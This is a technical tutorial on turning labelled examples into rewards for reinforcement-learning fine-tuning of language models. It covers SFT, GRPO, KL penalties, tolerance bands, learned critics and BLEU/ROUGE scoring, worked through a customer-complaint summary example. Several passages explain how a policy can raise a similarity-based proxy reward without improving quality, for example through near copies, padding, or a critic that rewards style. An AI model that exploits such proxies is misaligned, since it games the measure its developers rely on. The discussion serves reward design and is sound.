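# Building a Reward from Labelled Examples, and the Risks of Optimising a Similarity Score

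## Labelled examples, rewards and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a task. The model writes several outputs for the same input, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For many tasks, nobody has a scoring procedure, but people often have past examples of inputs with outputs that someone competent wrote.

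A retailer's staff might condense customers' complaints into short case summaries. One customer writes 300 words about a dishwasher that arrived on 3 March and leaks. An engineer has come twice, costing her a day's pay each time, and she wants her money back instead of another visit. The summary on file reads: "Dishwasher delivered 3 March leaks. Two engineer visits failed. Customer wants refund, refuses third visit." The retailer has thousands of such pairs but no formula for scoring a new summary's quality. Some equally good summaries would share few words with the one on file, yet changing the single word "refuses" to "accepts" would make this good summary harmful.

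Arithmetic is easier to check. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20, which makes 77. A few lines of code can extract the final number from the model's output and compare it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, classify answers by whether a "reasonably simple automatic procedure" can verify them. Integers and short expressions meet this test, but a mathematical proof does not, even when the dataset contains a good proof to compare it with. Case summaries belong with proofs, although Tang and colleagues concede that the boundary is blurry. A program could confirm that a summary gives the right delivery date, but not that it tells a caseworker what she needs to know.

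The summary on file is the *label*, the known good answer that the dataset pairs with an input. Papers also call it the reference or the ground truth. The *output* is the text the model produces for the same complaint. The *true quality* of an output is how well it serves the task's purpose, as careful human experts would judge it.

Experts cannot judge every output during training because there are too many. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues on training a model in mathematics, describes a run with a pool of about 144,000 questions and 64 outputs sampled per question. One full pass over that pool would produce more than nine million outputs to score. Training therefore relies on a *reward*, a number that a program computes for each output. A *proxy reward* is a reward that stands in for true quality but agrees with it only in part. Similarity to the label is a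 proxy reward, and even the check against 77 is a slightly imperfect one, since a lucky guess earns the same 1 as sound reasoning.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct use of a label is imitation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this, which gives each possible output a probability, is called a *policy*. Below, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for input x, and ℓ is the label.

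Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the label, token by token. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = − Σₜ log π(ℓₜ | x, ℓ₁ … ℓₜ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the label's token at position t. Suppose a label has only three tokens, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, and the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If training lifts all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.32. The sum runs over the label's tokens alone: as Lambert explains, the usual practice masks out the tokens of the input, so that the model learns to write summaries and does not also learn to write complaints.

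The model generates no text of its own during this process. At every position, it receives the label's earlier tokens and predicts the next one. The loss measures only how much probability the model gives to the label's wording. If the label is worded differently, the loss gives no credit for a summary that opens "Customer requests refund for leaking dishwasher", even though every caseworker might be happy with it.

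### One step of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning the model does write. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is now winding down, describes the cycle as "sample, grade, update". With the comparison between outputs spelled out, one step on the dishwasher complaint goes like this:

1. The policy writes several summaries of the complaint. They differ because the program picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability.
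2. The reward function gives each summary a number.
3. The algorithm compares each number with what it could have expected for this complaint. The result is the *advantage*, positive for a summary that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, making summaries with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

For every output y, the gradient of log π(y | x) gives a direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. The algorithm moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative.

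*DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one formula with different contents. Supervised fine-tuning takes its texts from the dataset and gives each a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning takes its texts from the policy and weights them by how well they scored. So the reward can strengthen only what the policy already writes at least occasionally. OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model on a task where its success rate is zero. For example, if the policy's summaries never mention that a customer wants a refund, there is no sampled summary in which the reward could reinforce mentioning it.

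### The objective and the KL penalty

Repeated over many inputs, these steps push the policy towards a maximum of

J(π) = E[ r(x, y, ℓ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over the inputs in the dataset and the outputs the policy generates for them, and r is the reward. The *starting model*, π₀, is the model before reinforcement learning began. Without the second term, the objective would be only to maximise the average reward, whatever sort of text achieves it.

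The second term is the *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the starting model. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over the outputs that the policy writes, of

log ( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The penalty is zero when the two models agree. Suppose, for example, that β is 0.04. A summary that has become four times as likely as under the starting model then adds 0.04 × log 4, or about 0.055, to the penalty, which is much less than a rise in reward from 0.6 to 0.8. A text that has become a million times as likely adds about 0.55, which is more than most improvements in a reward between 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore largest for texts that the starting model would almost never have written. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less free to pursue reward.

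Many current training runs leave the penalty out. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for part of a widely used open-source training library called TRL, gives β a default of zero and cites several studies in which training worked without the penalty. Lambert connects this practice to the training of reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is less prone to *over-optimisation*, which means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings higher true quality. A similarity score does not offer the same assurance, so those who build a reward from similarity to labels should be slow to accept the default.

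### Comparing outputs within a group

Step 3 needs some estimate of what reward to expect. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, takes the estimate from the outputs themselves. It samples a group of outputs for one input, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

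Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the dishwasher complaint and the reward function gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Customer is unhappy with a recent purchase." | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 | much less likely |
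| "Dishwasher leaks; customer asks for another engineer." | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 | somewhat less likely |
| "Dishwasher leaks after two engineer visits." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | somewhat more likely |
| "Dishwasher delivered 3 March still leaks after two visits; customer wants refund." | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 | much more likely |

The calculation divides the sum of squares by the number of outputs, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by one less than that number, which gives advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39 but does not change their order.

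Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. In the summary with the request for another engineer, the request is the opposite of what the customer wants, but the description of the leak is correct. The update makes both parts less likely because the algorithm cannot locate the error within one text. It relies instead on many outputs. The leak also appears in the two summaries with positive advantages, and over many groups, content that tends to accompany high rewards becomes more likely.

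The advantages also measure only how each summary compares with the rest of its group. The summary with a reward of 0.6 becomes more likely, although it omits the refund, because the group's average was lower. In a group of four poor summaries, the least poor would also become more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards, which matters more for similarity scores than for right-or-wrong rewards. If the four rewards had been 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, the advantages would still have been −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A spread of 0.06 therefore affects the policy update as strongly as a spread of 0.6, even if differences that small are meaningless.

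*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if an output is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. In a group with one right answer in four, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A group that is all right or all wrong gives no signal. Similarity scores, by contrast, seldom tie exactly, so nearly every group produces an update, including groups in which the ranking is mostly noise. Hugging Face offers a setting that turns off division by the group's standard deviation, but the size of the update then depends on the raw scale of the reward, which must be chosen carefully.

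GRPO grew out of an older method, PPO, which Schulman and colleagues set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO gets its expected reward from a second model, the value model, which learns during training to predict how much reward will follow from each point in a text. For language models, the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. Accurate predictions are also hard to learn for the earlier tokens, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO uses the group mean instead of a value model, which requires sampling many outputs per input.

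GRPO also kept PPO's clipping. For each token in an output, the algorithm computes the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the output. Once that ratio moves outside a set range around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. Clipping restrains the policy within a single round of updates, but the policy can still drift far over thousands of rounds, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

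### Where the label enters

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the label is used only as an input to the reward function. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) treats question answering as single-step reinforcement learning. The policy receives only the question and writes a response. The reward is a function of the question, the response and the label, and is traditionally some measure of similarity between the response and the label.

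Training software keeps the same separation. Each record in the example dataset in OpenAI's guide has the user's question in one field and the expected answer in others, which only the grader reads. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library passes every dataset column except the prompt to the reward function under the column's own name, such as "ground_truth". The retailer would put each complaint in the prompt column and the staff member's summary in a separate column.

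Developers should check this separation before any run begins. If a formatting mistake puts the label in the prompt, the policy can get full reward by copying it, without learning anything useful for future complaints, which arrive without labels. When the separation holds, the label influences the policy only through one number per output. Two different labels that gave the four summaries the same scores would therefore produce the same update. Any detail in the label that the scoring procedure ignores, such as the date, the refund or the word "refuses", has no effect on training.

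The outcome therefore depends mostly on the scoring procedure. To derive a reward, the builder first decides what a score should measure when labels are the only evidence of quality, then chooses a score that a program can compute. The next step is to learn how that score fails, including how a policy could raise it without writing better summaries, and to test it on outputs whose quality people have already judged. The builder then trains the policy, monitoring it throughout with a measure other than the reward. Testing before training takes a few hundred human judgements, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise waste the training run.

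## Deriving a reward from the labels

Supervised fine-tuning can use a dataset of labels directly. Building a reward from the same labels takes more work, because it requires sampling summaries, scoring them and deciding what makes two summaries alike. The builder should therefore first know what reinforcement learning would add.

### What reinforcement learning adds, and what it costs

During supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to continue from the label's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lists this mismatch among the weaknesses of imitation. A model that opens a case summary in a way no staff member would has never practised recovering from such an opening. Reinforcement learning gives it that practice. Because the reward applies to the finished text, a summary that leaves out the refund can also score lower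 for the omission, even if every word in it is plausible.

The other argument concerns *forgetting*, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities, such as following instructions, by an average of 33.2 percentage points. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, then took models that performed equally well on the new task and compared their scores on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning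 lowered them as it improved performance on the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

Their explanation starts from the fact that many policies can solve the same task. In a small test, a network had to name any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. The supervised labels came from one arbitrary choice among the valid answers, whereas the reward accepted them all. The model forgot more when training moved its probabilities on the new task further from their starting values, as measured by the KL divergence. A curve fitted to that distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small test and 71% among the language models. Reinforcement learning moved the probabilities less because it only reweights answers the model already gives. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory,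 though only for a simple model that outputs one token. In that model, training on labels that are all correct still causes forgetting if it also fits the style in which someone wrote them.

Negative feedback on bad outputs did not matter much. When Shenfeld and colleagues sampled answers from the model and reinforced only the correct ones, the model forgot roughly as little as it did under GRPO. Supervised training could even beat reinforcement learning if the labels were the correct answers closest to what the model already did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests a compromise that uses less computation: sampling new outputs at the start of each pass over the data and fine-tuning on those. This reduced forgetting, but sampling only once, from the starting model, did not prevent it.

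The size of the advantage is disputed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) claims in its subtitle that supervised fine-tuning "forgets far less than you think". It objects that some earlier studies used one fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone, and it cites work in which smaller learning rates preserved more general ability with comparable gains on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues did vary their settings, so the objection weakens their result less than it weakens others.

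A reward built from labels may also fail to protect against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used a reward that checked for success, and their theorem covers only rewards of 0 or 1. They show that, under certain conditions, training converges to the policy nearest the starting model among those that earn full reward. If full reward requires the label's own wording, that policy may be as far from the starting model as the one supervised fine-tuning would reach. The protection therefore depends on a reward that accepts many good outputs.

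Reinforcement learning also needs substantial computation and careful tuning, and it can struggle to recover expert behaviour that imitation learns efficiently, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Generalization of SFT*. If the proxy reward is flawed, its optimum can be text that nobody would want, whereas the optimum of supervised fine-tuning is at least the labels, which someone competent wrote. The retailer should start with supervised fine-tuning at several learning rates, checking the model's older abilities as well as its summaries. If a score on whole summaries can detect the remaining faults, reinforcement learning is worth trying, starting from the fine-tuned model.

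### The exact-match reward

The simplest reward that labels can provide is

r(y, ℓ) = 1 if y = ℓ, and 0 otherwise

Its average over the policy's outputs is the probability that the policy writes the label:

E[ r(y, ℓ) ] = π(ℓ | x)

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule, that the average of any reward of 0 or 1 is the probability of success. The derivative of a logarithm then gives the gradient:

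∇ π(ℓ | x) = π(ℓ | x) · ∇ log π(ℓ | x)

The last factor is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning moves the parameters. Training on the exact-match reward moves them in the same direction, but the update is multiplied by the label's probability. For a three-token label with a probability of 0.1, the update is a tenth as large. The dishwasher summary on file has perhaps 20 tokens. If the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the whole label has a probability of about one in a million, and the update is close to zero.

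In practice, the policy would learn nothing from most inputs. With 64 sampled summaries, the chance that at least one matches the label is about one in 16,000, and a group without a match gives no signal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect with an image classifier, which can be trained by either reinforcement learning or supervised learning. When the classifier started with a low rate of correct guesses, reinforcement learning on a reward of 0 or 1 made no meaningful progress, even with very many samples per image, while supervised training improved it steadily.

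The same paper compares how strongly each method weights an input whose success probability is p. Plain reinforcement learning gives every input a weight of 1, and supervised training gives it 1/p. GRPO gives it 1/√(p(1 − p)), because it divides by the group's standard deviation. When p is one in a million, these weights are 1, a million and a thousand, respectively. But GRPO's larger weight has no effect when every reward in the group is zero.

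Conversely, the equation lets us treat supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on an exact-match reward, with each success weighted by 1/π(ℓ | x). Both Wu and colleagues and *GFT* (2026) derive this form, and *GFT* calls the reward signal "extremely sparse". Wu and colleagues blame the weight for poor generalisation, since it produces very large gradients when the model gives the label a low probability. To correct this, they multiply the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% with the changed loss. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the same weight as useful, because it gives difficult inputs more influence on training.

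The two positions are easier to reconcile once we see that they refer to different probabilities. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, p is the chance of any correct answer, so a low p means the question is hard. For Wu and colleagues, it is the chance of one particular wording, and a low value may mean only that the model would have worded the same answer differently. The probability of a case summary is mostly of this second kind.

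The changed loss is also a first step towards partial credit. It has the same gradient as a reward that gives 1 for each label token the model guesses correctly from the label's earlier tokens, so one wrong guess no longer reduces the whole reward to zero. But it still gives no credit for wording that differs from the label's. A reward for whole summaries has to give some credit to outputs that differ from the label, and more to those that are closer to it.

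### Choosing the reward by the policy it produces

Someone has to choose how steeply partial credit falls with distance from the label. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets this rate by choosing the reward whose trained policy gives the data the highest likelihood, so the problem of optimising the policy sits inside the problem of optimising the reward.

*Inner problem:* for a given reward r, find the policy πᵣ that maximises E[ r(y, ℓ) ] + λ · H(π)

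*Outer problem:* choose r to maximise E[ log πᵣ(ℓ | x) ]

H is the *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, and λ is its weight. The entropy term replaces the KL penalty, but it favours variety instead of closeness to the starting model.

A single number shows how the two problems interact. Suppose the retailer wants to predict how many days a complaint will take to settle. Similar complaints take m days on average, with a variance of s = 4, so they typically differ from the average by about two days. For each complaint, the policy draws its prediction from a normal distribution with mean a and variance v. The reward is minus u times the squared error:

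r(y, ℓ) = −u (y − ℓ)²

The prediction and the label each scatter around their own mean, so the average squared error is (a − m)² + v + s. Leaving out a constant, the inner problem is to maximise

−u [ (a − m)² + v + s ] + (λ/2) log v

Whatever u is, the best mean is a = m. The derivative with respect to v is −u + λ/(2v), which is zero when

v = λ / (2u)

The reward's steepness therefore determines how varied the trained policy's predictions are. For the outer problem, a normal distribution with the correct mean gives the data the highest likelihood when its variance equals theirs. Setting v = s gives

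u = λ / (2s)

With λ = 0.1 and s = 4, u should be 0.0125. The natural-looking choice of u = 1 gives a variance of 0.05, which is far too small. Complaints that take two days longer than average are common in the data, but under this policy they lie almost nine standard deviations from the mean. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) rises from 2.1 to 39.4. Without the entropy term, the variance would shrink to zero and the policy would predict the average every time.

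When the label is a list of numbers, a matrix U replaces u:

r(y, ℓ) = −(y − ℓ)ᵀ U (y − ℓ), with the best U equal to (λ/2) Σ⁻¹

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies around its expected value and how the numbers vary together. The resulting reward is proportional to minus the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures an error relative to the data's scatter. Suppose the retailer also predicts the number of engineer visits, with a variance of 0.25, and the two quantities vary independently. The weights are 0.0125 for days and 0.2 for visits. Being wrong by one visit lowers the reward 16 times as much as being wrong by one day, because visits are more predictable.

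With this reward, the inner problem is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ q), where q is the distribution that generated the labels. Averaged over the labels, the reward for an output y is λ log q(y | x) plus a constant, and adding the entropy term gives −λ times the divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(q ‖ π). Lambert explains the difference by where the samples come from. Supervised training averages over the labels, so it penalises a policy for giving little probability to what people wrote. Because KL(π ‖ q) averages over the policy's own outputs, minimising it penalises writing what people would not have written. A policy that can match q exactly minimises both divergences, but one that cannot will tend to cover everything under KL(q ‖ π) and to concentrate on a common kind of answer under KL(π ‖ q).

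For text, the equivalent calculation uses the KL penalty from the previous section. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(y, ℓ) / β )

With β at 0.04, the odds of producing a summary that scores 0.8 rather than one that scores 0.6 are e⁵, or about 148, times what they were under the starting model. Doubling all the rewards would raise that factor to about 22,000, so the scale of the reward and the penalty weight β have to be chosen together. A carefully calculated u has an effect only if the builder turns off GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

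Benechehab and colleagues tried two ways of finding U for real data. The quick way estimates Σ from the training labels as a whole. That estimate includes variation that the inputs explain, so it can overstate the noise and make the reward too lenient. The other way solves both problems numerically, training the policy repeatedly as U changes. On artificial data, this search started at u = 1 and ended close to the theoretical value.

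They used the quick method for two classification tasks, predicting credit defaults and identifying poker hands. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

| Test | Likelihood training | Plain distance as reward | Reward fitted to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, accuracy | 79.8% | 75.5% | 82.0% |
| Credit default, AUC | 70.5% | 57.7% | 71.3% |
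| Poker, accuracy | 48.6% | 38.2% | 52.4% |

These tasks encode each class as a list with a single 1 in its own position, so all wrong classes are the same distance from the right one. The plain-distance reward is therefore the exact-match reward on a different scale, and it did worst throughout. The credit task has only two classes, so changing U can only rescale the reward relative to the entropy term. The improvement from 75.5% to 82.0% suggests how much the result depends on the balance between the two.

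In a third set of tests, a model learned to predict the next state of a simulated running robot from three datasets. Likelihood training had the lowest negative log-likelihood, at 0.47 to 0.73, compared with 2.08 to 2.32 for the numerically fitted reward and 4.20 to 7.96 for plain distance. But likelihood training had the worst mean squared error, at 4.25 to 5.39. The fitted reward scored 1.76 to 2.31, and plain distance did almost as well, at 1.74 to 2.41.

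So the method did not beat likelihood training on likelihood, and there was little reason to expect it to, since supervised training optimises likelihood directly. The case for the fitted reward must depend on other benefits, such as smaller errors or less forgetting, but Benechehab and colleagues did not measure forgetting. The exact formula also assumes normally distributed data and a squared-distance reward, and none of the experiments used text. The same group later built a reward for language models from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For case summaries, the useful part of the present result is that a reward scaled too steeply for its penalty makes the policy much less varied than the labels.

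### Tolerance bands for numeric labels

Real durations are seldom normally distributed. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained language models to read New York transit alerts and predict how many minutes a disruption would last. Half of their 21,092 incidents ended within 13 minutes, but the mean was 42.6 minutes and the longest lasted more than two days. With labels like these, a few extreme cases can dominate a squared-error reward.

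They limited the reward with a *tolerance band*, a range around the label within which a prediction earns credit. Let e be the absolute error and δ the width of the band on either side. The binary version pays 1 if e is less than δ and 0 otherwise. The shaped version pays

r = max( 0, 1 − (e/δ)^α )

With δ = 10 minutes, a prediction that is off by 4 minutes gets a reward of 0.6 when α is 1 and 0.84 when α is 2. Raising α makes the reward flatter near the label and steeper at the edge, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the binary reward.

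In a matched comparison, replacing the shaped reward with the binary one lowered the share of predictions within five minutes of the truth by about 11% in relative terms. The binary reward treats errors of one minute and nine minutes as equally good, so the policy cannot learn from it to prefer the smaller error. Fang and colleagues expected unbounded error to be too unstable as a reward, but using minus the absolute error lowered the same share by only about 3%.

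The best model trained on the shaped reward came within five minutes in 47.1% of cases, against 34.9% for the best conventional regression method. The regression method had a lower mean absolute error, 30.9 minutes against 38 to 40 for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The reward explains this pattern because any prediction outside a ten-minute band earns zero, whether it misses by 11 minutes or 11 hours. Widening the training band from 10 to 30 minutes reduced the mean error by 2.9% but lowered five-minute accuracy by 11.3%. The results support a shaped band over a binary one, but Fang and colleagues did not compare these models with one fine-tuned on the labels by supervised learning, so they did not show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

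A builder should take δ from the task. If the retailer books engineers by the day, predictions within half a day may be equally useful. A band narrower than the error in the labels would reward fitting noise. It can also bring back the problem with exact matching, since a group of predictions that all fall outside the band produces no update. Starting training with a wide band and narrowing it later would reduce that risk.

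### Learning the reward from labels and outputs

A case summary has no single number whose error the retailer can measure. One alternative to designing a distance is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is close to the best possible. Cai and colleagues apply it to language models that reason in writing before they answer. Their outer objective is again the likelihood of the labels. They cannot compute it directly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that might precede the answer. They show that the reward can climb towards the objective by changing in this direction:

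(average gradient of r on the labels) − (average gradient of r on the policy's outputs)

Each step raises the reward for text like the labels and lowers it for text like the policy's current outputs. Once the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, the increase and decrease cancel.

Cai and colleagues train a *critic*, a language model that receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and must pick the expert's answer or declare a tie. The critic gets a reward for choosing correctly, and the policy gets one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. In a tie, each gets a smaller reward. The same model plays both roles, and training alternates between them.

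They tested the method on three tasks: a number puzzle in which the model has to make 24 from four integers, general mathematics, and poetry, where another language model compared each poem with the expert's. The puzzle results are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other results are for a model with 7 billion.

| Task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned critic | Reward from a true checker |
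|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, accuracy | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

Much of this gain seems to come from longer reasoning. On the puzzle, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 40.7% however many tokens it could use. The policy trained with the critic scored 33.1% with 256 tokens but 61.3% with 4,096. A task that needs little reasoning, such as condensing a complaint, might gain much less.

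The method is also sensitive to changes in its design. On the mathematics task with the smaller model, the full system reached 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Removing the store of past answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting old mistakes, lowered the result to 35.4%. When the critic judged answers singly instead of in pairs, accuracy fell to 36.9%. A critic that judges one answer at a time has nothing to compare it with, and its verdicts approach random guesses as the policy improves.

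A critic can also learn to judge style instead of content. If experts wrote every label and the policy wrote every output, style may be the easiest way to tell them apart. Staff at the retailer leave out articles such as "the" and the model does not, so the critic could reward terse summaries regardless of content. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counters this by treating policy outputs as good if their final answer agrees with the expert's, and corrupted copies of the expert's text as bad, so style no longer separates the two groups. The paper acknowledges that an output can reach the expert's answer and still contain errors in its reasoning.

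Summaries have no final answer to compare, but the retailer could still make corrupted copies of its labels. For example, changing "refuses" to "accepts" in a copy of the dishwasher summary would teach the critic that one wrong word can make a summary harmful, even when it is written in the staff's own style.

The critic keeps changing while the policy trains, so the same summary can receive different rewards at different points in a run. A rising reward may mean that the summaries have improved or that the critic has become more likely to give poor summaries high scores. Testing the critic against human judgements before the run is also weak evidence of how well it will score outputs at the end.

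## Scoring outputs by the words they share with the label

The simplest way to give partial credit is to count the words that an output shares with the label. This needs no trained critic, so a given output receives the same reward throughout a training run. Researchers in translation and summarisation designed the best-known scores of this kind to evaluate finished systems. A score used as a training reward must also rank several outputs for the same input.

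### Edit-distance ratio

An *edit distance* is the smallest number of changes that turn one text into another. RapidFuzz, an open-source library for comparing texts, bases its standard ratio on two kinds of change, inserting a character and deleting one. If the texts have m and n characters and the distance is d,

edit ratio = 1 − d / (m + n)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no character in common score 0. Replacing a character counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The better-known Levenshtein distance counts a replacement as one change, and RapidFuzz's *levenshtein_normalized_distance* (2026) divides that distance by the length of the longer text. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

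The dishwasher summary on file has 107 characters, including spaces and punctuation. Changing "refuses" to "accepts" takes ten changes, which gives a ratio of 1 − 10/214, or 0.95. Changing "3 March" to "8 March" takes two and gives 0.99. The ratio depends on how many characters differ, so a wrong digit lowers it less than a harmless synonym does.

The same formula works on whole words, and then every wrong word counts equally, regardless of length. The comparison below uses words.

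### BLEU

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) scores machine translations. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) explains its premise that a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional's. BLEU measures closeness by the *n-grams* the two translations share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n usually ranges from 1 to 4.

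For each n, the *precision* pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the label. Without a safeguard, an output consisting of "refund" 15 times would have a single-word precision of 15/15, because "refund" is in the label. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as the label contains it:

pₙ = Σ min(count in output, count in label) / (number of n-grams in output)

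The repeated "refund" now scores 1/15.

A very short output can still have perfect precision. Every n-gram in "Dishwasher delivered 3 March leaks" occurs in the label, although the summary omits the engineer visits and the refund. To prevent this, BLEU includes a *brevity penalty*. For an output of c words and a label of r words,

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

With 5 words against the label's 15, the penalty is e⁻², or about 0.14. The full score is

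BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Because the precisions are multiplied together, a single zero makes the whole score zero. A short output often shares no four-word run with the label, so most software offers smoothing, such as adding 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction.

BLEU also accepts several labels for one input. An n-gram then counts as a match if it occurs in any of them, and r is the length of the label closest in length to the output.

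Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate translations by three computer systems and two human translators, and found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of monolingual English speakers. But that correlation is across only five translators, each scored on many sentences, so accidents of wording could average out, which can't happen when a reward scores a single summary. They also computed the brevity penalty over the whole test set to allow some freedom in the length of single sentences.

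### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for evaluating summaries. Whereas BLEU divides the matches by the length of the output, the basic form of ROUGE divides them by the length of the label, which makes it a measure of *recall*:

ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (number of n-grams in label)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the label has n words,

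ROUGE-L recall = LCS / n

An output with all 15 words of the label in reverse order would have a ROUGE-1 of 1 but a ROUGE-L of only 1/15.

Recall ignores anything the output adds. Many programs therefore also report F1, which combines recall with precision. For an output of m words, the F1 version of ROUGE-L is

F1 = 2 · LCS / (m + n)

This score equals the edit ratio computed on words, so trying both means testing the same reward twice. Turning one text into the other means deleting the first text's words that are outside the longest common subsequence and inserting the second's. The edit distance is therefore d = m + n − 2 · LCS, and substituting this into the edit ratio gives the same formula.

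### Three outputs scored against one label

The label is "Dishwasher delivered 3 March leaks. Two engineer visits failed. Customer wants refund, refuses third visit." Suppose the policy writes three summaries:

- **Paraphrase:** "Leaky dishwasher, received 3 March. Two repairs failed. She wants money back, not another attempt."
- **Near copy:** the label with "refuses" changed to "accepts".
- **Padded copy:** the whole label, followed by "The customer contacted us about this and hopes for help."

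If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the label, the paraphrase and the near copy have 15 words each, and the padded copy has 25. No output is shorter than the label, so the brevity penalty is always 1.

In the near copy, the changed word prevents one word, two pairs, three triples and three runs of four from matching the label. The precisions are 14/15, 12/14, 10/13 and 9/12, so BLEU is 0.82. The padded copy contains every n-gram in the label, but its extra words increase the denominators. Clipping excludes the second "customer" from the matches, so the precisions are 15/25, 14/24, 13/23 and 12/22, and BLEU is 0.57. The paraphrase shares six single words and one pair ("3 March") with the label but no triples, so its BLEU is zero, or 0.13 with add-one smoothing.

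| Output | Edit ratio (words) | BLEU | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Near copy | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Padded copy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

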